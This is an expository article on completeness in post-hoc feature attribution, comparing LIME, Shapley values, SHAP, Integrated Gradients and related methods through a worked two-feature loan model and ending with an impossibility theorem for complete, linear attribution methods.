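# Completeness in post-hoc explanation, and why faithful explanations of single decisions do not add up to an understanding of the model

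## Explaining one decision and understanding a whole model

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training. The most familiar kind takes one output, such as a credit score, and divides it among inputs such as income and repayment history. Some of the best-known methods satisfy completeness, which means that the shares add up exactly to the output minus a reference value. Researchers disagree about what a user learns from such shares, and about whether many explanations, each accurate for its own case, amount to an understanding of the model.

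A model here is a function that takes a list of features (the recorded facts about a case) and returns a number, the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods for dividing up scores, assumes nothing else about the function, which may be a neural network, a large collection of decision trees or anything else that turns inputs into numbers. When the task is to choose between classes, such as approving or refusing a loan, the score measures the model's support for one of them. Training fits the function to past examples, without anyone writing it by hand, and the result is often too large to read. A bank can therefore have every number in its own model and still not know why the model turned a customer down.

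Different people want post-hoc explanations for different reasons. US law requires a lender that refuses an applicant to send a notice listing the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that both the regulation and its purpose require those reasons to be the real basis of the decision. A clinician may want to check that a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. Developers usually want to find faults. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on test posts. An explanation of one of its decisions picked out words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject. On a new set of web pages about the two subjects,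 the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%.

Training a simple model in the first place would avoid the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues preferred a procedure that works on any model, because many of the most accurate classifiers of the time were not interpretable and the procedure would also work on future classifiers. Industry has largely taken the same approach. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Of the firms already using AI, 81% used some explainability method, and 64% used SHAP, which applies a rule from game theory for dividing payoffs. Among firms using AI or planning to, 46% said they only partially understood the technology, largely because they had bought models from outside suppliers.

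### A loan model with two features

Suppose a lender's model uses two yes/no features. The first, x1, is 1 if the applicant has a steady income and 0 if not. The second, x2, is 1 if the applicant has a clean repayment record and 0 if not. The model approves only applicants who have both, so its formula is f(x1, x2) = x1 × x2, where 1 means approval and 0 means refusal.

| Steady income (x1) | Clean repayment record (x2) | Score | Decision |
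|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Refuse |

Any lender could understand this model without help. That simplicity makes it useful here, because anyone can check a claim about an explanation against four rows.

A feature attribution explains one output by giving each input feature a number for its contribution. For the approved applicant, it would give one number for the steady income and one for the clean record. A contribution only makes sense relative to something, so these methods need a baseline, which is a reference input or a distribution of inputs to compare the output against. Sarpong and Commey list the common choices, including an all-zeros input, the population average and a draw from the training data.

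The choice of baseline matters even in a model this small. If the approved applicant is compared with an applicant who has neither feature and scores 0, the difference to account for is 1. The baseline could instead be the average score of the lender's applicants. If half of them have a steady income, half have a clean record and the two are unrelated, the model approves a quarter of them, so the average score is 1/4 and the difference to account for is 3/4. Neither baseline determines how to split the difference between two features that add nothing to the score separately.

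An attribution of this sort is a local explanation, which means it explains the model's output for one input. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines the explanation procedure as one that takes a function and a single point and returns an explanation of the function at that point.

Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness for a particular input, as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents what the model does with that input. An unfaithful explanation can still convince people. Suppose the lender tells the applicant in the second row of the table, who has a steady income and a blemished record, that the refusal was due to unsteady income. Lenders do refuse people for that reason, so the explanation sounds right, but it is false of this model and this applicant. *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025)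 follows Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) in calling such an explanation plausible rather than faithful, and adds that a faithful explanation may be hard to understand.

Shanklin and colleagues note that some authors use "completeness" to mean faithfulness. For attributions, completeness means that they sum to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. A user who has these values can check completeness with a calculator, but checking faithfulness requires some comparison with the model's behaviour.

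Global understanding means knowing how the model behaves across its whole input space, well enough to predict its outputs on new inputs. The table provides this for the loan model, but it doubles in length with every yes/no feature the lender adds, and with twenty features it would have more than a million rows. People need a shorter way to understand a realistic model, and local explanations are one candidate.

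### Three questions about a refusal

We can ask at least three questions about the refused applicant with a steady income and a blemished record: why the applicant got this score, what would change it, and how the model treats applicants in general.

A feature attribution directly addresses only a single decision, such as why one applicant got a particular score. It compares the model's output for that applicant with a baseline and divides the difference among the input features. Sarpong and Commey call this a narrow problem compared with the wider task of explanation.

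An applicant who asks what would change the score usually needs a different kind of explanation, a counterfactual. Günther and colleagues study a version that finds the nearest input that receives a different decision. This too is a local explanation, since it starts from one input. For the applicant with the blemished record, the nearest such input is the same person with a clean one. An applicant with neither feature must change both, because changing one leaves the score at 0. If a lender advised that person only to "find steady work", following the advice would lead to a second refusal. Sarpong and Commey warn against drawing this kind of advice from an attribution by treating the feature with the largest share as the one to change. An attribution is measured relative to a chosen reference, whereas the effect of intervening on a feature is a causal matter. They regard confusion between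 the two as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings.

A regulator, or a bank deciding whether to use the model, would want to know how it treats applicants in general. Ribeiro and colleagues made much the same distinction between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. A local explanation does not directly address the general question, because it concerns only one input. Someone who has the whole table can work out why any applicant was refused and what would reverse the refusal, but someone who has an explanation of one row may know very little about the other three.

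### LIME and its authors' warning

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, illustrates both the uses and the limits of local explanations. LIME makes many variants of one input by deleting parts, such as words from a text or patches from an image. It runs the model on every variant and weights each result by the variant's closeness to the original input. Then it fits a simple model to the weighted results, typically a linear one with a handful of features, and the coefficients of this model are the explanation. Formally, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g matches the real model f on the variants, πx is the weighting by closeness to the input x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

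On the loan model the arithmetic is short. Start from the approved applicant, use each of the four possible applicants once, and halve the weight for every feature taken away: 1 for the approved applicant, 1/2 for each applicant with a single feature, 1/4 for the applicant with neither. The linear model with the smallest weighted squared error is

g(x1, x2) = −4/9 + (2/3)x1 + (2/3)x2.

LIME's linear fit gives the approved applicant a score of 8/9, while the true score is 1. The error grows from 1/9 for that applicant to 2/9 for the applicants one step away and 4/9 for the applicant with neither feature, who gets a score below zero. Centring the same procedure on that last applicant, with the weights reversed, lowers both coefficients from 2/3 to 1/3, although the loan model is the same. The first pair of coefficients adds up to 4/3, more than the difference of 1 between the scores for refusal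 and approval. LIME aims for a good fit nearby and does not impose completeness.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that "local fidelity does not imply global fidelity", since a feature that matters across the whole model may not matter near a given input, and vice versa. An explanation faithful everywhere would also be faithful locally, but they thought finding one that people could read remained a challenge for complex models. They also noted that if the model is highly non-linear even near the input, a faithful linear explanation may not exist.

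LIME still did well in their tests of local fidelity. They trained two kinds of classifier on book and DVD reviews and limited each decision to at most ten features, so they knew which features each classifier relied on. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. This is good evidence about single decisions by fairly simple models, but, as the loan example shows, we can conclude little from it about the rest of the input space.

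Ribeiro and colleagues nevertheless hoped that local explanations of a well-chosen set of cases would give a global understanding of the model. Defenders of SHAP and of Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, put more weight on completeness, which they see as a guarantee that the explanation accounts for the whole score. Critics object that a correct total still leaves open how the model behaves. Others would rather read or test the model directly, among them Cynthia Rudin, who in 2019 called for a stop to post-hoc methods. Günther and colleagues give this view some support by conjecturing that a model has useful local explanations at every point only if it is already simple.

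## The case for completeness: shares that add up to the output

As a formula, completeness requires that the attributions φ1, φ2, …, φd of an input's d features satisfy, for every model f, input x and baseline x′,

φ1 + φ2 + … + φd = f(x) − f(x′).

When the baseline is a distribution of inputs, the average output over that distribution replaces f(x′), as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) describes. Economists who study cost sharing call the completeness condition "efficiency", the SHAP paper calls it "local accuracy", and the papers on DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks, call it "summation-to-delta".

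Other papers use "completeness" for properties unrelated to a total. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses it for how well an attribution reveals all the features that predict the outcome. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) also discusses "model completeness", which means that a set of human-readable concepts, such as wheels in a picture of a car, holds enough information to reproduce the model's outputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) calls a ranking of features complete if it puts every pair in order.

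### Why the total should come out right

Completeness hardly needs an argument in cost sharing. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) describes the standard problem, in which several agents make demands, a function gives the cost of meeting them all, and a rule divides that cost. If the shares come to less than the cost, part of the bill goes unpaid. A model's score is not a cost that has to be paid, so defenders of completeness in explanation need other reasons.

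One reason is that simpler ways of giving credit lose part of the output or count it twice. One simple method removes each feature on its own and measures how far the score drops. For the approved applicant in the loan model, removing either the income or the clean record lowers the score from 1 to 0. Each feature gets a credit of 1, for a total of 2, although the applicant scores only 1 more than someone with neither feature.

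A lenient lender would approve anyone with at least one of the two features. Removing either feature from the same applicant leaves the score at 1, so each feature gets 0 and nothing accounts for the approval. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, begin their case for DeepLIFT with a small network that behaves much like this lender. They point out that the network's gradient, meaning its slope with respect to each input, is also zero when both inputs are 1. Completeness requires the shares to total 1 for both lenders.

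Defenders also want the shares to be in the units of the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call completeness a sanity check that the accounting is "somewhat comprehensive". They think it clearly desirable when people use the score as a number and not just to pick a label, as with a model that estimates insurance premiums. If the estimate is £620 for one customer and £500 for the baseline customer, the attributions are sums of money that total £120. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, add that completeness gives meaning to an attribution's size and sign. On this reading, +£80 means that a feature contributed £80 of the increase, and −£20 means that it held the premium down by £20.

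These are good reasons to want a correct total, but completeness is a weak condition by itself. For the approved applicant, shares of 1/2 and 1/2 add up to 1, and so do shares of 100 and −99. Any reason to prefer one set of shares over another has to come from the rest of the method.

### Shapley values: averaging over orders of arrival

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the gains of players who cooperate. Let v(S) be the payoff that a group of players S can obtain on its own, with v(∅) = 0 for the empty group. When player i joins S, the payoff changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is the player's marginal contribution to that group. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these contributions over all groups S that do not contain i:

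φi = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here d is the number of players and |S| is the size of the group. The weight is the probability that, if the players arrive in random order, exactly the members of S arrive before i. Each player's share is therefore the average, over all possible orders of arrival, of what they add when they arrive.

The shares add up to the right total because the intermediate values cancel within each order. If A, B and C arrive in that order, they receive v(A) − v(∅), v(AB) − v(A) and v(ABC) − v(AB), which sum to v(ABC) − v(∅). Every order gives this same total, so the average over orders does too.

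Štrumbelj and Kononenko first proposed using the rule to explain models' predictions in 2010, according to *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for computing Shapley values. The features become the players. In the simplest version, v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. The output for the empty group is then f(x′), which need not be 0, so the features share f(x) − f(x′). For the approved applicant and a baseline of (0, 0), the calculation has only two orders:

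| Order | Steady income adds | Clean record adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | f(1,0) − f(0,0) = 0 | f(1,1) − f(1,0) = 1 | 1 |
| Record first | f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 1 | f(0,1) − f(0,0) = 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The feature that arrives last gets all the credit, and the averaging evens this out.

The main argument for Shapley's rule is that it is the only one that meets a short list of conditions. The usual list is efficiency, symmetry (interchangeable players get equal shares), the null-player condition (a player who never adds anything gets nothing) and additivity (the shares in a sum of two games are the sums of the shares in each game). Shapley's own list had only three axioms (see the entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics), because his version of efficiency also covered null players.

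Sarpong and Commey outline why no other rule satisfies the axioms. Consider a game that assigns 1 to any group containing all the members of some set T, and 0 to every other group. Players outside T never add anything, so they get nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and efficiency makes each share 1/|T|. Every game is a weighted sum of games like this, so additivity determines the shares in all other games. The loan model with a baseline of (0, 0) is one of these games, with both features in T, so its shares of 1/2 follow from symmetry and efficiency alone.

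Efficiency rules out alternatives such as the Banzhaf value, which Sarpong and Commey also discuss. The Banzhaf value averages a player's marginal contributions to all groups of the other players, weighting each group equally. If the lender required a third feature for approval, each feature would add 1 only to the group containing both of the others, which is one of four possible groups. Its Banzhaf value would be 1/4, and the three shares would total 3/4 instead of 1.

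Neyman (1989) showed in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that these axioms fix the shares in a given game even if they are imposed only on games built by adding and subtracting that game's subgames. This weakens the objection that the axioms constrain a rule's behaviour on all games, including many that correspond to no model anyone uses.

### Neural networks: passing the score back through the layers

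A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the signals from the layer below, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes on the result. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed dividing up an image classifier's score by working backwards through this computation. The output unit starts with a "relevance" equal to f(x). In their basic rule, a unit k with relevance Rk sends to each unit i that feeds it the amount

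Rk × ai wik / Σh ah whk,

where ai is the activity of unit i, wik is the weight of its connection to k, and the sum runs over all the units that feed k. These fractions add up to 1, so each unit hands down exactly what it received. The total therefore stays the same from layer to layer, and the relevances of the pixels add up to f(x).

A single unit can compute the loan model as max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), which is 1 for the approved applicant and 0 for the other three. The approved applicant's two features contribute equally to the sum, so if the rule leaves out the constant −1, it gives each feature 1/2 of the score.

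Bach and colleagues warned that a decomposition can add up to the output without being meaningful. Their example divides a linear classifier's score in proportion to the size of each term, ignoring the signs. If one feature adds 3 to the score and another subtracts 1, the score is 2 and the shares are 3/2 and 1/2. The shares add up to the score, but the feature that lowered it gets a positive share.

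DeepLIFT divides up the difference between the network's scores on an input and on a reference input, rather than the score itself. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on the method, already contains the summation condition. The method runs the network on both inputs and records how much each unit's activity differs between them. A multiplier is the contribution of one unit's difference to another's, divided by the first unit's difference, so it is like a slope over a finite step. Shrikumar and colleagues combine multipliers by a chain rule, in which the multiplier from input xi to output z is the sum, over the intermediate units yj, of the multiplier from xi to yj times the multiplier from yj to z.

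This rule preserves the total. If we multiply each input's difference by its multiplier into yj and add the results, we get the whole difference in yj. If we then multiply the difference in each yj by its multiplier into z and add those results, we get the whole difference in z. In the one-unit loan network with reference (0, 0), x1 + x2 − 1 rises by 2, from −1 to 1, while the output rises by 1, from 0 to 1, so the multiplier for that last step is 1/2. Each feature contributes 1 to the rise of 2, so its share of the output is 1/2.

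Sundararajan and colleagues objected that layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that differ inside but give the same output for every possible input. This happens because the chain rule for slopes does not carry over to finite steps, and it can happen even though each set of attributions adds up correctly. Someone who only wants to know how the output depends on the inputs has no use for that difference. They therefore required implementation invariance, meaning that models with identical outputs receive identical attributions.

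### Integrated Gradients: adding up slopes along a path

Their own method has its origin in economics. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, extended Shapley's value to games with infinitely many players, none of whom matters individually. Applied to costs, the Aumann–Shapley rule raises all demands together from zero, in fixed proportions, and charges each one at the rate at which its own growth is raising the cost. Integrated Gradients does the same with a model's output, along the line from the baseline to the input:

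IGi = (xi − x′i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the line from x′ to x, the output's rate of change is a sum with one term per feature. Each term is the slope with respect to that feature times the rate at which the feature changes. Integrated Gradients integrates each term along the line to get that feature's share. The shares therefore add up to the integral of the output's whole rate of change, which is f(x) − f(x′).

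To apply the method to the loan model, we can treat x1 and x2 as continuous. The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (α, α). The slope of x1 × x2 with respect to x1 is x2, which equals α on the line, and the integral of α from 0 to 1 is 1/2. The same holds for x2, so each feature again gets 1/2.

The path matters most when a model's output levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-feature example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0 to 1, but the slope at the input is 0, so an explanation based on that slope alone gives the feature zero credit. Integrated Gradients includes the slope between 0 and 1, where the output rises. In practice, it approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

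Integrated Gradients and Shapley values do not always agree. Suppose the loan model were x1 × x2². All four applicants would get the same scores as before, and the Shapley values would still be 1/2 each, because they depend only on those four scores. Integrated Gradients would give 1/3 to the income and 2/3 to the repayment record, because it splits such a product in proportion to the exponents, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show. It depends on the model's outputs for inputs between 0 and 1, which no applicant can have. This is hard to justify for yes/no features but more reasonable for pixels or income amounts.

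Sundararajan and colleagues gave a similar example, the function min(x1, x2) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1, the smaller value, which limits the output, whereas Shapley values split it equally. The researchers wrote that preferring either answer "seems somewhat subjective".

### Which axioms single out Integrated Gradients

Every smooth path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives shares that total 1, so the straight line is not the only path that satisfies completeness. For example, if the income feature grows as t and the repayment feature as t², with t running from 0 to 1, the same calculation on x1 × x2 gives shares of 1/3 for income and 2/3 for repayment.

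Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line in two steps, both of which turned out to need correction. They first claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, linearity (the attributions for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sums of their attributions) and the dummy condition (a feature the model doesn't depend on gets 0). They then claimed that, among methods that follow a single path, only Integrated Gradients always treats symmetric features equally.

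The claim about path methods relied on a 2004 theorem by Friedman about cost sharing. Lundstrom and colleagues found that the theorem does not transfer to neural networks. In Friedman's setting, costs never fall when demand rises and nobody pays a negative share, but a network's output can fall as well as rise, and its attributions can be negative. A method whose path doubles back therefore satisfies all four axioms, although it is not among the methods Friedman's theorem describes. To exclude such paths, Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no attribution may be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values to their actual values. With this axiom, every method that qualifies is an average over paths that never double back. Shapley values are one such method, averaging over all the paths that change one feature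 at a time.

The symmetry claim failed because the condition applies only when two features have equal values and equal baseline values. Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021 that a path can run straight in those cases and bend in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then proved four corrected results:

| Methods under consideration | Axioms that leave only Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Methods that follow one path without doubling back | Symmetry; no effect from a change of units |
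| All baseline attribution methods | Completeness; linearity; non-decreasing positivity; no effect from a change of units; proportionality |
| All baseline attribution methods | Completeness; linearity; dummy; symmetric monotonicity; for networks with kinks, also non-decreasing positivity |
| Baseline attribution methods for very smooth functions | A fixed way of splitting products of powers; continuity under Taylor approximation |

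Switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius is an example of a change of units. Proportionality applies to models whose output depends only on the sum of the features. When the baseline is zero, it makes each attribution proportional to the feature's value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this seems more sensible for investors sharing a return than for machine learning. Under symmetric monotonicity, if the output's slope is everywhere at least as great for one feature as for another, the first must get at least as much attribution per unit of change. In the last row, the splitting rule already includes completeness.

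These theorems provide weaker support than the word "unique" suggests. Shapley values also satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy condition and symmetry, so the choice between the two methods depends on the more specialised axioms, which are the easiest to dispute. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist. Critics have gone further and proved an impossibility theorem that assumes completeness and linearity.

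### SHAP and the missing symmetry axiom

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought these lines of work together. They noticed that LIME, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and three earlier uses of Shapley's formula all explain an output with a function of the form

g(z) = φ0 + φ1z1 + … + φdzd,

where zi is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. They then stated three conditions. Local accuracy means that g matches the model's output when every feature of the input is present. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets 0. Consistency covers changes to the model: if a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same in every group of features, its attribution must not fall. According to their main theorem, only Shapley values satisfy all three.

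This gave Lundberg and Lee a way to repair LIME, whose coefficients for the approved applicant added up to 4/3. They kept the weighted linear fit but changed the weights. In particular, they put infinite weight on the case with every feature present and the case with none, so the fit has to be exact in both, as completeness requires. On the loan model, the new fit gives φ0 = 0 and 1/2 for each feature. It is less accurate than LIME's for an applicant with only one of the features, giving a score of 1/2 where LIME's gave 2/9 and the true score is 0.

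The uniqueness theorem also had a gap. Lundberg and Lee adapted it from a 1985 result by Young but dropped his symmetry assumption, which they claimed was redundant in their setting. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gave a counterexample showing that the assumption is needed, and proved the theorem with it restored.

The loan model shows the problem. Suppose a method always adds the income first and the repayment record second, and credits each feature with the change it makes to the output. The income gets 0 and the record gets 1. These shares add up, and absent features can be given 0. The method is also consistent, because each share is one of the feature's marginal contributions and so cannot fall when all of them rise or stay the same. But the shares are not the Shapley values. The correction doesn't undermine SHAP, which satisfies symmetry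 anyway, but it does mean that the result depends on an assumption about equal treatment as well as on the requirement that the shares add up.

Saabas values, a shortcut for explaining decision trees, show what consistency adds. They are calculated by following an input down the tree and crediting each test with the resulting change in the average output. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) notes that they always satisfy local accuracy but violate consistency. If all four types of applicant are equally common, the average score is again 1/4. When a tree tests income first, the average for the approved applicant rises from 1/4 to 1/2 and then to 1, so income gets 1/4 and the repayment record gets 1/2. When a tree tests the record first, the shares swap. The two trees make identical decisions and their shares both total 3/4, but each feature's share depends on the order of the tests. SHAP averages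 over both orders and gives each feature 3/8.

### What the features are compared with

Changing the baseline changes the comparison being explained, so the correct shares can change completely. Sarpong and Commey work through the product x1 × x2 at (1, 1) with a baseline of (1, 0). In the loan model, this compares the approved applicant with someone who has a steady income and a blemished record. The outputs still differ by 1, but all of that difference is now attributed to the repayment record, because the income is the same in both cases.

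There is no general rule for choosing a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one with an output near zero, such as a black image, so that the attributions divide up the output itself. But Integrated Gradients always gives 0 to a feature that already has its baseline value. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that with a black baseline, the black pixels in a photograph of a blackbird get no credit even if the model relied on them. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they used the background frequencies of the four letters as the baseline, or used shuffled copies of the sequence as baselines and averaged the results.

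SHAP usually takes the average output as its baseline, so it also requires choosing a value function, v(S), for when some features are absent. Lundberg and Lee defined it as the model's average output among inputs that share the known features, which is the conditional version. To make the calculation easier, they suggested assuming that features are independent. This amounts to filling in the absent features from the data without regard to the known ones, which is called interventional SHAP. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only if the features are independent.

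Adding a third feature to the loan data, whether the applicant holds a store card, shows how they can differ. The model does not use this feature. In this example, everyone with a clean record holds a card and nobody else does. Steady income is unrelated to either, and each feature is present in half the applicants. The approved applicant now has all three features, and the table gives that applicant's shares under each choice.

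| Comparison | Difference to share | Steady income | Clean record | Store card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with no features | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Baseline with steady income only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average applicant, interventional | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
| Average applicant, conditional | 3/4 | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Every row satisfies completeness. In the last row, the store card gets as much credit as the repayment record, although the model never uses the card. This happens because conditional SHAP assigns credit for information, and knowing that an applicant holds a card is as informative as knowing that the record is clean.

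Specialists disagree about which version to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while according to Sarpong and Commey, the widely used KernelSHAP procedure is interventional by default. *shapr* criticizes the interventional version for running the model on implausible combinations of features, such as an applicant with a clean record and no store card. The training data contained no such applicant, so the model's output for one has little practical meaning, and the resulting shares can mislead when features depend strongly on one another.

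The conditional version also has a problem, because it requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another. Sundararajan and Najmi show in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) that this version is highly sensitive to sparse data and can produce counterintuitive attributions. For example, if no two applicants in the data report the same income, averaging over everyone who shares one applicant's income returns that applicant's own score. Income alone then seems to account for the whole decision, even if the model ignores it.

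*InstaSHAP* (2025) describes the trade-off as one between the algebraic structure of the model and the statistical structure of the data. It favours conditional SHAP, arguing that the alternatives overemphasise the algebra. For some users, though, the algebra matters more. For example, a lender who must say whether its model relied on store cards needs the answer 0, but conditional SHAP gives 1/6.

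## The objection: adding up does not show how the model behaves

Completeness is a single equation, but an explanation of a model with d features contains d numbers. Someone could pick all but one of those numbers at random and still satisfy completeness by giving the last feature whatever remains. Rescaling all the numbers usually works too. For the approved applicant in the loan model, LIME's coefficients of 2/3 and 2/3 add up to 4/3 instead of 1. Multiplying both by 3/4 gives 1/2 and 1/2, and subtracting 1/3 from the income coefficient gives 1/3 and 2/3. Both new pairs add up to 1, and anyone could compute them without looking at the model again.

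Haddad, Barkan and colleagues make the same point about image classifiers in *Soft Local Completeness* (2025). A flat attribution map, which gives every pixel the same share, satisfies completeness once scaled to the right total, yet it explains nothing. The supplement shows another map, for a photograph of a jellyfish, which they made by adjusting random numbers until the total was right. That map is mostly noise. They conclude that completeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation.

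Defenders of SHAP and Integrated Gradients can accept all this, because those methods also rely on symmetry, linearity and the other axioms to determine how the total is divided into shares. The critics make a stronger claim, that even these shares can be identical for models that behave very differently.

### Three lenders with the same shares

An averaging lender scores each applicant with the average of the two features. The table shows how this lender, the strict lender of the original loan model and the lenient lender each treat an applicant who has both features, with a baseline of (0, 0).

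| Lender | Score with both features | Score with one | Score with neither | Shares for income and record | Loss from removing one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: x1 × x2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| Lenient: x1 + x2 − x1 × x2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| Averaging: (x1 + x2)/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both features must have a Shapley value of 1/2 for every lender, because the difference to be divided is always 1 and each lender treats the two features alike. Integrated Gradients gives the same answer. At the point (α, α) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope for income is α for the strict lender, 1 − α for the lenient one and 1/2 for the averaging one, and each of these averages 1/2 along the line.

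An applicant who is thinking of leaving a steady job before the loan goes through needs to know whether the lender is the strict one or the lenient one, because leaving would lead to a rejection only with the strict one. An explanation that attributes half the score to income is consistent with both lenders.

Removing one feature at a time distinguishes the lenders, as the last column shows. The resulting credits are right for this applicant, although defenders of completeness reject such credits because they need not add up to 1. A method whose credits must add up to exactly 1 cannot produce them.

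Using the average applicant as the baseline would separate these three lenders, but not every pair of lenders that behave differently. If half the applicants have each feature and the features are unrelated, the shares are 3/8 each for the strict lender, 1/8 each for the lenient one and 1/4 each for the averaging one. A fourth lender, who approves people with both features or neither, has the same average score as the averaging lender, 1/2, and the same shares, 1/4 each. Yet this lender would reject the applicant entirely if one feature were missing.

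### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that coincidences of this kind are unavoidable for a large group of methods and models. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. They use "linear" more narrowly than Sundararajan and colleagues did, to mean that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the same attribution as it would from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP both qualify. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but did not prove one.

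They treat the reading of an attribution as a hypothesis test. Suppose a user wants to know whether a small rise in income would raise or lower an applicant's score. The null hypothesis is that it would raise the score, and the alternative is that it would lower it. The user sees the attributions and applies a rule, possibly a randomized one, to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. The rule's specificity is its probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true. Its sensitivity is its probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is true. Both figures are for the model on which the rule does worst.

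A user who ignores the attributions and rejects with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ. According to the theorem, no rule that relies on a complete and linear method can beat this:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A rule with a sensitivity of 90%, for example, can have a specificity of at most 10%.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the baseline gives some weight to values more than δ away from the applicant's value, where δ is the largest change the user is asking about. When the baseline is the training data, a single example that far away is enough.

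The other assumption is that the class of possible models includes ones that behave in whatever way the user is asking about inside the interval and continue piecewise linearly outside it. Neural networks of modest size meet this condition. Linear models do not, and most attribution methods identify them correctly.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved the result for continuous features. They say the same proof would work for discrete features with more than a few possible values, so the theorem does not cover the yes/no lenders, which only illustrate the problem.

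### How distant cases determine the attribution

A model with one feature shows the mechanism. Suppose the feature is income on a scale from −1 to 1, the applicant's income is 0.1, and the baseline is uniform over the scale. The model gives a score of 0 to anyone whose income is within 0.2 of the applicant's, and −1.25 to everyone else. The interval from −0.1 to 0.3 covers a fifth of the scale, so the average score is 4/5 × (−1.25) = −1. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to be 0 − (−1) = 1, even though changing the applicant's income by less than 0.2 would not affect the score.

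Other models give the same attribution, or a different one, with no regard to what happens near 0.1:

| Score for incomes near 0.1 | Score elsewhere | Average score | Attribution | Effect of a small raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat at 0 | −1.25 | −1 | 1 | None |
| Rising through 0 at slope 1 | −1.25 | −1 | 1 | Higher score |
| Falling through 0 at slope 1 | −1.25 | −1 | 1 | Lower score |
| Flat at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

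The models with an attribution of 1 also have the same score at 0.1 and the same average, so knowing those numbers would not help the user either. The sudden jumps at the edges of the interval do not matter much, because replacing them with steep slopes changes the average only slightly, and slightly adjusting the −1.25 value restores it.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved the general version. For any behaviour near the input and any number, a rich enough class of models contains one that behaves that way and has that number as its attribution. When there are several features, they build the model as a sum of one-feature functions, and linearity lets them handle each feature separately.

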